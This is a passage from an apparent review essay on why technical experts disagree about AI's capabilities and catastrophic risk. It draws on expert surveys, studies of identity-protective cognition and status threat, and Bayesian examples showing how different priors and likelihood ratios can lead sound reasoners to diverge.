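# Worldview, identity and evidence in technical experts' attitudes toward AI

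## What AI experts disagree about, and how a change of mind is measured

Technical experts, the people who build or study software, machine learning or mathematics professionally, disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how dangerous it is. Differences in training do not obviously explain this. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilization, while LeCun puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, puts it at 99%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates and surveyed other experts to find out why the estimates differ so much.

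The dispute continues. In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned the same month of a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon.

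### Capability and risk

The term "AI skeptic" can refer to two different views. Capability skeptics think AI can do less, or will progress more slowly, than most of their peers think. Risk skeptics think catastrophe from AI is very unlikely, whatever AI can do. An engineer who expects AI to take over most of her job within two years, but thinks unemployment is the worst that will come of it, is a risk skeptic and not a capability skeptic. Her colleague may think the same systems are unreliable and overrated, and for that reason fear what will happen when a government connects them to its weapons. He is a capability skeptic and also a concerned expert, meaning someone who thinks AI has a substantial probability of causing catastrophe.

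In surveys too, experts' views on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming are a poor guide to whether they worry about catastrophic risks. Field asked 111 experts about AGI, which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce it, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them accepted the second statement without accepting the first. The opposite combination is also common. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 51% of whom called AGI inevitable. Of that 51%, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment (making AI act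 on human values) as their main worry. The figure was 1% among those who did not think AGI inevitable, so the two views are still related.

Adopters, the experts who use AI tools heavily in their own work, can hold any of these views. Heavy use is a habit, so a concerned expert can be an adopter as easily as a risk skeptic can.

### Who counts as an expert

Surveys of AI experts differ in whom they ask. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to people who had posted papers in four AI-related sections of the preprint server arXiv, which could include physicists who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited only people who had published at six leading venues. Field required a single accepted paper or a year of machine-learning work. The 1,013 experts in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts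 View Artificial Intelligence* all lived in the United States and had written for or presented at one of 21 conferences, some of which were on business, policy or ethics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead looked for experience with AI risk, and nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on the subject for two years or more.

The choice of which experts to survey can determine the result. In the Pew sample, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business. Among the same experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades. A pollster could therefore produce a large "shift in expert opinion" by recruiting more professors, even if nobody changed their mind. Selecting people because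 they work on AI risk creates a more serious bias, because few people spend years on a danger they think is imaginary. Such a group may well know the arguments best, but its views can't show how common concern is among technical experts in general. A petition can't show this either. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show that many insiders hold this view, but not what share of insiders do.

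### What researchers worry about, and what the question does to the answer

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to learn what worries researchers about AI without suggesting answers. They invited 99,516 authors, chosen at random from a longer list, to take a survey that was open for a month in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people in universities and research organisations. Respondents could answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

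No single worry dominated, though malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) and existential risk (3.4%) were less common. Overall, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers lie mainly in how people use it.

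That conclusion goes somewhat further than the question allows. A researcher who gives human extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about fraud, which is certain and already here, so a ranking of concerns doesn't show how likely researchers think each risk is. The team also counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the five categories make up at most 12% of answers, well above the 3% for existential risk that made the headlines but still well below the roughly one quarter that mention some kind of misuse or overuse. The answers also date from mid-2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development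 of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so comparing them doesn't establish a trend.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to surveys that present respondents with a specific worry. In 2023 AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Dietterich was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. He also doubted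 that most respondents were doing any careful risk analysis. If people who find the questions misguided decline, as he did, the results leave out their views. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered both complaints in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. On refusal, she points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole group. A small informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of nonrespondents had stayed away because of their opinions, an estimate she thinks is too high. Since about 15% of those invited took part, that tenth would be about 8.5%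 of everyone invited. If they would all have answered zero, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the true median lies at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers instead of the 50th, a small change. The calculation is weakest in its assumption about the other nonrespondents, which nobody can fully check.

Framing is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts varied the wording of its extinction question and got medians of 5% or 10% each time, which is reassuring as far as it goes. But Grace also cites a study by other researchers in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates came out nearly a million times lower. Not every question is so delicate: Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and a sample of the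 public when AI will have experiences of its own, some by fixing the date and others by fixing the probability, and found no significant difference between the two versions. As for the UCL survey, its open question escapes most of Dietterich's complaint about framing, while his point about refusal bears on it more heavily. The 4,260 analysed responses amount to about 4% of the people invited. (The 7.6% that the UCL team reports counts everyone who started.)

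### Worldview, identity and status

Three terms recur in explanations of the disagreement, and they are useful only if a researcher can measure each without measuring the others.

A worldview is a set of general assumptions, such as how fast the world changes or how far to trust theory, that a person brings to many questions. Field comes closest to measuring one. He found that his respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But the statements he gave them were all about AI, so the clusters partly consist of the same opinions that a worldview is supposed to explain. A cleaner questionnaire would use questions that don't mention AI, such as how often confident theoretical arguments about unprecedented events have turned out to be right.

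Identity consists of the groups people count themselves part of and the picture they have of themselves. A researcher can ask how much being a programmer, a mathematician or a member of the AI safety community matters to someone, preferably before AI comes up. Status threat is the prospect that a skill which earns a person respect or influence will lose its value. An outsider can estimate it from how much of the person's income and reputation depends on work that AI now does. A person can have one without the other. A retired mathematician may have a strong professional identity but no status left at risk, while a contractor who writes code purely for the money may face a status threat without identifying much as a programmer. Concern for status can push people toward any view of AI, since an adopter may sell AI consulting and a safety researcher's influence may depend on the danger being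 real.

The puzzle can now be stated as a testable claim that skeptics and adopters share expertise but differ in their conclusions. Either part of that claim could be false.

To show that people are equally expert, a study has to compare their publications, years of practice or tested knowledge, and the result can depend on which knowledge it compares. The safety researchers in Field's sample reported more familiarity with AI safety theory than his other respondents did, but slightly less with machine learning, so neither group reported knowing more about both. A study can show that people reach different conclusions only if they answer the same question and understand it in the same way. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Two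 experts could therefore hold the same view but seem to disagree if each quoted only one of those statements.

### How evidence should change a probability

To say whether people respond properly to evidence, one needs a standard for what the proper response is. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence. The old odds express the prior, which is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. For example, a prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

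Suppose an expert gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI will do most programming work within five years, and then a new model passes a demanding test. She judges a pass 60% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying her initial odds of 1:4 by 3 gives 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. A colleague who accepts the same ratio but began at 1% moves from odds of 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of just under 3%.

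Both experts have tripled their odds, as the rule requires. Yet she has changed her estimate by 23 percentage points and he has changed his by two, so he will look stubborn to anyone who measures the change in points. He may be wrong, but if so the error is in his prior or in the ratio he accepted, and his response to the test is not evidence of bias. A third expert might suspect that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data. He would think a pass about equally likely either way, put the ratio near 1, and rightly keep his original estimate.

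Strong enough evidence outweighs such differences. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the first expert ends above 99% and her colleague at about 91%. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, describes science at its best as a way of accumulating evidence this strong, because people will never agree on subtle questions of priors. She thinks researchers will almost certainly not build as robust a case about AI risk as the one linking tobacco to lung cancer, because the technology changes faster than they can study it. She still has some hope of a workable consensus.

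### Measuring a change of mind

The easiest method is to ask people the same question before and after they see the evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results from a Harvard event whose organisers did this. Such ratings show whether the answers of people in the room changed, and by how much, but not whether the arguments changed them. Someone who answers twice in an evening may want to please the organisers or seem open-minded, and the audience chose to come. Each person's two answers also need to be linked, because averages can hide changes. If ten people's ratings rise by ten points and ten others' fall by ten, the mean stays the same.

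In a matched panel, researchers survey the same people at intervals over months or years and compare each person's answers. This prevents them from mistaking a change in who was recruited for a change of mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of this kind with computer scientists, economists and technologists. Later rounds include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. A panel cannot isolate the cause of a change, however. One round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, opened on 20 April 2026 with questions about how long a software task AI could complete. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, the evaluation group METR published a new Anthropic model's result on the benchmark used in those questions. Anyone who answered after that date may have been reacting to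 the result, to other news, or to their own experience with the tools. Panels also lose members over time, and those who leave may differ from those who stay.

Random assignment can show whether a text caused a change of mind. Field's respondents rated nine statements, read one of four texts that a computer picked at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Because the texts were assigned at random, a larger average change among Russell's readers than among the magazine's would count as an effect of Russell's text. But with 111 people and four texts, each text had only about 28 readers, and their answers varied widely, so a gap of less than roughly 0.6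 points on the five-point scale between two groups' final ratings could easily be chance. Comparing each person's change narrows that margin without removing it. Reading for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for working with a tool for a year.

None of these methods alone is enough to judge whether a change of mind, or the lack of one, was reasonable. To judge that, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how likely the result is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. They would then have to compare the actual change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule implies.

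The experts' disagreement has three competing explanations. The first is that identity and status shape their judgement, so they resist or welcome evidence depending on how it would affect their standing and self-image. The second is that they reason soundly from different starting assumptions, so the same evidence leads them to different conclusions. The third is that they have read and tried different things, and would agree more if they had seen the same arguments and had the same experience with the tools.

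## The view that identity and status shape expert judgement

Accepting some conclusions about AI would lower an expert's standing among colleagues or damage her picture of herself. If experts judge the evidence for such conclusions more harshly than other evidence, people with the same training will disagree, and more training won't resolve the disagreement. The best-known theory of this kind comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studies why Americans disagree about risks such as climate change and nuclear waste. Most of his subjects were members of the public, but his theory bears on experts because it predicts that people who are better at handling evidence can end up more biased.

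### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, start from the fact that people depend on groups with a shared moral outlook for friends, trust and often work. Sometimes a person's answer to a factual question becomes a sign of membership, as has happened with the causes of global warming in the United States. One citizen's opinion has a negligible effect on the climate or climate policy, but if it conflicts with her group's, she may lose her friends' trust and perhaps business as well. It is therefore in her interest to interpret the evidence as her group does, even though everyone is worse off when all groups do this. She may do it without being aware of it. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition and regards it as a form of psychological self-defence.

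He and his colleagues think the conditions for it are rare. Americans don't divide by party over antibiotics or mobile phone radiation, and on such questions the researchers expect people with better reasoning skills to get closer to the truth.

It takes little skill to know what one's friends believe, but more to find a flaw in a study that contradicts them. People with that skill are under the same social pressure as everyone else to defend their group's position, and they are better equipped to do so. For example, two programmers may dislike a new benchmark result that favours AI. One can only complain about it, but the other knows to ask whether the test questions leaked into the training data and whether the comparison with humans was fair, and she finds a real flaw, as one usually can. If she never asks those questions about results she likes, her overall view can drift away from the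 evidence even if every one of her criticisms is correct.

A more familiar theory is that people disagree about risks because they understand science poorly. It predicts that political disagreement over a piece of evidence will shrink as skill rises, but Kahan's theory predicts that it will grow.

### Motivated numeracy and its replications

To find out which happens, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers) and then asked them to interpret a table. Some participants read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream. In one version, 223 people who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who went without it got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of users therefore improved, compared with 84% of non-users. The researchers chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts would make the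 cream look effective. One is to look only at users and compare how many got better with how many got worse, and the other is to compare only the number who got better in each group.

Other participants saw the same numbers but read that they showed whether crime had gone down or up in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the data supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

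Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. When the problem was about skin cream, numeracy made a large difference to accuracy but political outlook made no meaningful difference, and 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly. When it was about a handgun ban, only 57% of the top tenth did. Liberal Democrats did better when the data favoured the ban, and conservative Republicans did better when the data counted against it. In the researchers' statistical model, people whose side the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than people whose side it contradicted, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy scores and 45 points among those with high scores.

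Kahan and colleagues explain the wider gap by selective effort. In their account, even skilled participants accepted the shortcut's answer when it suited their side. Participants looked again when the answer was unwelcome, but only the skilled ones could then find the correct reading. This result made the paper famous, but the estimate was imprecise. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the data were also consistent with a difference of four points.

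Later experiments mostly failed to find the extra polarization. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people favoured their own side when reading the data, but did not find that numerate people did so more. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether the study was a convincing replication, and Kahan and his co-authors have argued that a fair test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans.

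Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, took up that objection. They cite one independent team that replicated the effect, in Australia, six failed replications and three mixed results. They ran their own experiment on 2,355 people from a national probability panel, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was representative enough. The experiment kept the original numbers and covered five topics, including gun control and illegal immigration. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants did better, and by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

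On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. The gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and two points, too few to distinguish from zero, among the more numerate half. That reversal comes from about a fifth of the sample and could be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues had also asked participants beforehand what they believed about the topic, because bias and differing prior beliefs can look alike. Adjusting for those beliefs reduced the overall effect of identity only slightly, to 8.1 points.

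Kahan's claim that identity affects how people read data has therefore held up better than his more surprising claim that skill worsens the effect. Studies have not shown that skill reliably worsens or removes it. How far this applies to experts is uncertain, since getting seven questions right on a nine-item numeracy test takes far less expertise than machine-learning research.

### Political camps and rigidity

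People on each side of a dispute tend to think the other side is closed-minded. Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether one side really is. Some think conservatives cling to their beliefs most, some think extremists on both sides do, and some think no camp is worse than another. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), researchers who held each of these three views designed a study together. They listed 44 ways in which rigidity had been measured. The only one they all accepted was how far people move toward the evidence they see.

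The team ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 American participants in total. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favour of each statement, and rated it again. One pair of statements was that the US economy performs better under Democratic presidents and that state economies perform better under Republican governors. Each participant saw only one statement from a pair.

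Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% of participants moved toward the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away from it. Ideology made little difference. Liberals moved by an average of 20 points and conservatives by 18 in the first study, and by 15 and 13 in the second. Extremism mattered slightly more. In the combined data, someone one standard deviation more extreme than average moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less on a scale from −100 to 100. The collaborators agreed on these figures but expected their colleagues to read them as support for opposite theories.

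This result counts against explaining a dispute by saying that one camp can't take in evidence. Differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how far ratings moved, but politics explained very little of it. The result is weaker evidence against Kahan, because his theory concerns unwelcome evidence in particular, and the main analysis averaged over statements that suited a participant and statements that didn't. A partisan who moved 30 points for welcome evidence and five for unwelcome evidence would have the same average as someone who moved 17.5 points both times. Participants also had little to lose by changing a rating, because no friend or colleague was watching.

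### Trained experts outside AI

Kahan's own study of professionals is the most encouraging evidence that training helps. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, on which he was the lead author, compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public. On climate change and other contested issues, the judges divided along cultural lines just as the public did. But when the task was to interpret a statute, cultural values predicted only the public's answers. The study's 217 lawyers resembled the judges, while its 284 law students were only modestly less biased than the public.

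On this evidence, professional training protects judgement only within the profession's own field. With AI, it is hard to say where that field ends. A researcher who trains models soon learns whether a training run has worked, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about AI-caused catastrophe. An expert's opinion on catastrophe may therefore be more like a judge's opinion on climate change than a judge's reading of a statute.

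Surveys of toxicologists found differences even in the judgements that their profession trains them to make. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, sent a questionnaire to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology in 1993 and got 150 back. Respondents' technical judgements varied with their employer, sex and worldview. Only about 21 of them worked in industry, so the survey can't establish much about employers on its own. An earlier survey in the United States had found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. *Evaluating chemical risks*, a survey of 312 British toxicologists, reports a similar difference between industry and universities.

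It is hard to infer a motive from a judgement. Of the Canadian toxicologists, 66% agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, but only 51% agreed that a chemical which causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. Bias could explain why they trusted animal studies less when the studies had found harm, but so could their knowledge that such experiments often use doses far higher than people encounter, which is a sound reason to draw the distinction.

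The surveys also don't show that employers changed anyone's mind. Lynn (1986) interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists and found links between their political values, their place of work and their scientific beliefs. The industry scientists tended to be more conservative than those in government and universities, even after Lynn allowed for age, sex, region, religion and family background. Perhaps workplace and beliefs are linked because chemical companies attract people who already worry less about chemicals.

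In *Who Said or What Said?*, Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream source, a source outside the mainstream, or no source. Economists agreed less with the same statement when its source was outside the mainstream or missing than when it was mainstream. Yet 82% said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

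An economist could defend part of this effect on the grounds that a respected name is some evidence that a claim has survived scrutiny, but not easily if she also holds that names shouldn't count. The lower agreement with unsigned statements suggests that respondents were deferring to authority as well as rejecting rivals.

George Borjas and Nate Breznau looked at an earlier stage, when researchers decide how to analyse their data. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, they used an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analysed the same data to estimate how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects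 on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it reported more negative ones. When participants reviewed one another's methods, they gave lower marks to teams with strong views in either direction.

This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. Analysts must choose which countries, years and control variables to include, and several choices are usually defensible, so a preference can change the result by influencing only a few of them. Tests of AI involve similar choices, such as which tasks to set, how much effort to put into prompting the model and which humans to compare it with. Still, ideology explains only a small part of the variation in the immigration results. Breznau and a large group of colleagues had analysed the same experiment in 2022 and concluded that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results.

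### Status and AI at work

Programmers facing AI less often have their membership of a political camp at stake than the value of a skill. Using AI can also lower a programmer's standing. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, a 2025 Harvard Business Review article by Oguz Acar, Phyliss Jia Gai and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code. Some believed it had been written with AI assistance and others without it. The engineers rated the code about equally in both cases, but they rated the programmer's competence 9% lower when they thought AI had helped. The penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men. Engineers who didn't use AI themselves imposed the harshest penalties, and the men among them were especially hard on women.

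Part of this penalty could be sound inference, because good code tells a reviewer less about the author's ability if a machine may have written it. That reasoning doesn't explain why women are penalised twice as much for identical work. The non-users' harsh judgements fit the status account well, since non-users have the most to gain from a norm that real engineers write their own code. But they may also underestimate the skill it takes to use the tools well because they have never used them, which would explain their harshness too. The experiment shows that using AI carries a social penalty. Because the engineers were judging a colleague's competence rather than AI's abilities, it leaves open whether that penalty changes anyone's estimate of what AI can do.

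Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, studied whether skilled professionals would share their expertise with other people or with AI systems. The 61 participants worked in human resources, marketing, sales or management, so they were not technical experts. Each completed a simulated task, such as dealing with an employee's private complaint about a manager, and explained their reasoning. Software turned their answers into a reusable "skill", a package of knowledge for doing similar work. Each participant was told, at random, that either human professionals or AI systems would use the skill, and then decided whether to release it. In the human group, 30 of the 31 participants agreed to release it, compared with 23 of the 30 in the AI group.

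Song and colleagues also asked whether sharing would reduce the influence participants had from their expertise. On a seven-point scale, answers averaged 4.07 in the AI group and 3.10 in the human group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the AI group's average was near the middle of the scale, so the typical participant didn't firmly expect to lose influence to AI. The groups differed more on whether receiving credit would make them more willing to share, averaging 6.07 in the AI group and 4.97 in the human group. This suggests that participants cared about recognition, although some preferred to stay anonymous.

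Five people in the AI group and one in the human group mentioned a fear of being replaced. If that fear is well founded, it isn't a bias. A worker may refuse to train her replacement because she has judged its abilities correctly. Status threat can therefore make people resist AI without making them skeptical of its capabilities, so inferring skepticism from resistance would be a mistake.

There is little direct evidence on programmers' professional identity. Melegati (2026), in *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, describes interviews that Schmitt and colleagues held with 11 engineers at one large software company. Junior engineers saw generative AI as a threat to their agency and their ownership of their work, while senior engineers saw it as a threat to their responsibility for the code and their control over it. Schmitt and colleagues didn't compare different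 jobs, which Melegati considers a serious gap. He expects developers and testers to react differently, because developers tend to look down on testing and AI may turn much of their own work into testing.

Most programmers may not feel threatened by AI. *At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues, 2026) cites two small surveys, one of 39 software professionals in Brazil and one of 99 programmers, in which most respondents saw no immediate threat. However, about half of the 99 programmers worried about the future, particularly for people starting their careers. The Brazilian responses date from 2024, when AI did far less of a programmer's work.

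### Motives in every camp

Adopters like to attribute skeptics' views to concern for status. A programmer who has spent 20 years learning to write elegant code has a reason to remember AI's blunders better than its successes, and so does a mathematician whose reputation rests on proofs that few others could have found. But pride in a craft can also make someone a good judge, because she sees flaws that a novice would miss.

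Adopters also have reasons to judge AI favourably. A manager who has told her superiors that AI doubled her team's output would lose face if she concluded that the gain was small, and a consultant who sells training in the tools would lose income. Staff at AI companies often hold shares whose value depends on investors believing that AI will be powerful and that governments will let companies sell it. This gives them a financial reason to be optimistic about AI's capability and relaxed about its risks.

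Some people resist that incentive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later said it would not take shares away from former employees. His case shows that money doesn't determine every insider's views, but also how it can shape opinion among those who remain, if the most worried people leave.

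For concerned experts, the motive is more often a sense of mission. An expert might have given up another career to work on preventing catastrophe, have closest friends who did the same, and draw a salary from donors who share the concern. She would lose a great deal by deciding that the danger was small, including the belief that her work might help to save the world, which few other jobs offer. Her position is close to the one Kahan describes, in which a factual belief holds a community together.

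His theory also implies that the pressure should vary by question. A programmer who wrongly dismisses a useful coding tool loses time as a result, perhaps within weeks. An expert who is wrong about a catastrophe in 2040 suffers no consequences from the error today, but colleagues can reward or punish the opinion at once. If identity drives the disagreement, camps should differ more over long-range risk than over what current tools can do. Differing priors would produce much the same pattern, however, because there is far more evidence about current tools than about 2040.

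### Correlation, selection and truth

A theory that can find a self-interested motive for any position can explain almost anything. When employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development, they supported a measure that could reduce the value of their shares. A proponent of the theory can still say that they wanted their colleagues' approval, or that regulation protects established companies from new rivals. If they had refused to sign, the proponent could have said that they were protecting the value of their shares. If the theory makes signing and refusing equally likely, neither is evidence for it.

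The survey evidence on AI and identity is mostly correlational. In the Pew survey, opinions differed by employer and sex, as they did among the toxicologists. The results are ambiguous in the same way, since people who trust AI companies are presumably more willing to work for them.

Attitudes can also create identities. A researcher may join the AI safety community because they find the arguments for catastrophe convincing, and a programmer who tries AI tools and finds them useless may start to take pride in working without them. A survey taken years later would find identity and opinion correlated among such people, even though identity had not shaped their original judgements. It may well shape their later judgements, since they now have friends and a reputation to protect.

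A better test would adapt Kahan's table to AI. Researchers could show engineers the results of a fictional trial of a coding assistant, with the column headings swapped for half of them, and show other engineers the same numbers labelled as a trial of keyboard layouts. If skeptics misread the table when it favoured the assistant, adopters misread it when it didn't, and both groups read the keyboard data equally well, lack of skill couldn't explain the errors. To separate identity from prior belief, the researchers would also have to ask each engineer beforehand what they expected the trial to find, much as Stagnaro and colleagues did with political topics.

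An expert's motive affects how strongly their statement counts as evidence, but even a proven motive would not show that the statement is false. The industry toxicologists may have been right about chemicals, and a programmer who hates AI may be right that its code is bad. Suppose that a company's researcher is biased by her job toward calling a new model safe, and would do so with 90% probability if it is safe and 60% probability if it isn't. When she calls it safe, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so a listener who began at even odds should move to a 60% probability that it is safe. She would call it dangerous with 10% probability if it is safe and 40% probability if it isn't. That verdict therefore favours danger by four to one, and the same listener should move to an 80% probability that the model is dangerous.

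This discount applies to her word, not to her arguments. If she publishes her test results and methods, other people can repeat the tests, and her salary doesn't affect what they find.

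## The view that experts reason soundly from different starting assumptions

Two experts can disagree for decades without either reasoning badly, if they started from different assumptions and have not yet seen the evidence that would outweigh those assumptions. Anyone who blames a lasting disagreement on bias has to rule out this possibility first, which is difficult.

### Unequal priors

Suppose a risk skeptic gives AI-caused catastrophe a probability of 0.12% and a concerned expert gives it 20%. Both then learn something they consider ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The skeptic's odds go from about 1:832 to about 1:83, or a probability of 1.2%. The concerned expert's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71%. Each has multiplied their odds by ten, as Bayes' rule requires, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

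More evidence of the same strength closes the gap eventually, provided that each piece is independent of the others:

| Pieces of evidence seen | Skeptic | Concerned expert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 2 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 3 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 4 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

So a field can look more and more polarized while everyone in it reasons well and is on the way to agreement. The skeptic is at 11% because she started so low that she needs three more pieces of evidence than the concerned expert to be at least as confident, not because she is stubborn.

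### Unequal likelihood ratios

Experts can also share a prior and still disagree about what a result means. Suppose two engineers both give a 20% probability to the claim that AI will do most of a research engineer's job within three years. A new model then passes a difficult benchmark. They agree that, if the test questions stayed secret, the model had a 60% chance of passing given that the claim is true and a 6% chance given that it is false, a likelihood ratio of 10. They also agree that if the answers leaked into the training data, the model had a 90% chance of passing either way, so the pass would not be evidence for or against the claim. But one engineer puts the chance of a leak at 5% and the other at 50%.

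Each engineer has to average over the two possibilities, that the benchmark leaked and that it didn't. The trusting engineer gets a likelihood ratio of about 6 and moves to 60%, while the suspicious engineer gets about 1.6 and moves to 28%. The pass also makes both of them more suspicious, because a pass is more likely if there was a leak. The trusting engineer's probability of a leak rises from 5% to 22%. The suspicious engineer's rises from 50% to 84%, so the next result on the same benchmark will impress her even less.

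An adopter may see this as inventing excuses, but an audit could settle the matter. If it showed that no answers had leaked, both engineers should apply the full ratio of 10 and end at 71%. If the suspicious engineer still refused to move, her doubts about the test could no longer explain her refusal.

### When the same evidence should push people apart

The two engineers at least moved in the same direction. When people move in opposite directions on the same evidence, psychologists call it belief polarization, and many have regarded it as plainly irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out mathematically when it is. If people differ only in how probable they find the hypothesis, and agree on how probable the evidence is under it, they must move the same way. They can rationally move in opposite directions if they also disagree about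 something else that affects what the evidence means. Two people who glance at an unfinished chess game may agree that white is winning but draw opposite conclusions about who plays better, because they disagree about who is playing white.

In one of their examples, a patient has one of four diseases, L1, L2, Y1 or Y2, and the treatment depends only on whether it is an L or a Y. Two doctors agree that a test names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The first doctor starts with probabilities of 5% for L1, 30% for L2, 40% for Y1 and 25% for Y2, so she thinks a Y disease is 65% likely. The second swaps the L and Y figures, giving 40% to L1 and 5% to Y1, and thinks a Y disease is 35% likely. Both then see two test results, one naming L1 and the other Y1. The first doctor thought L1 unlikely, so she suspects that result is wrong and becomes 82% confident of a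 Y disease. The second suspects the Y1 result for the same reason and drops to 18%.

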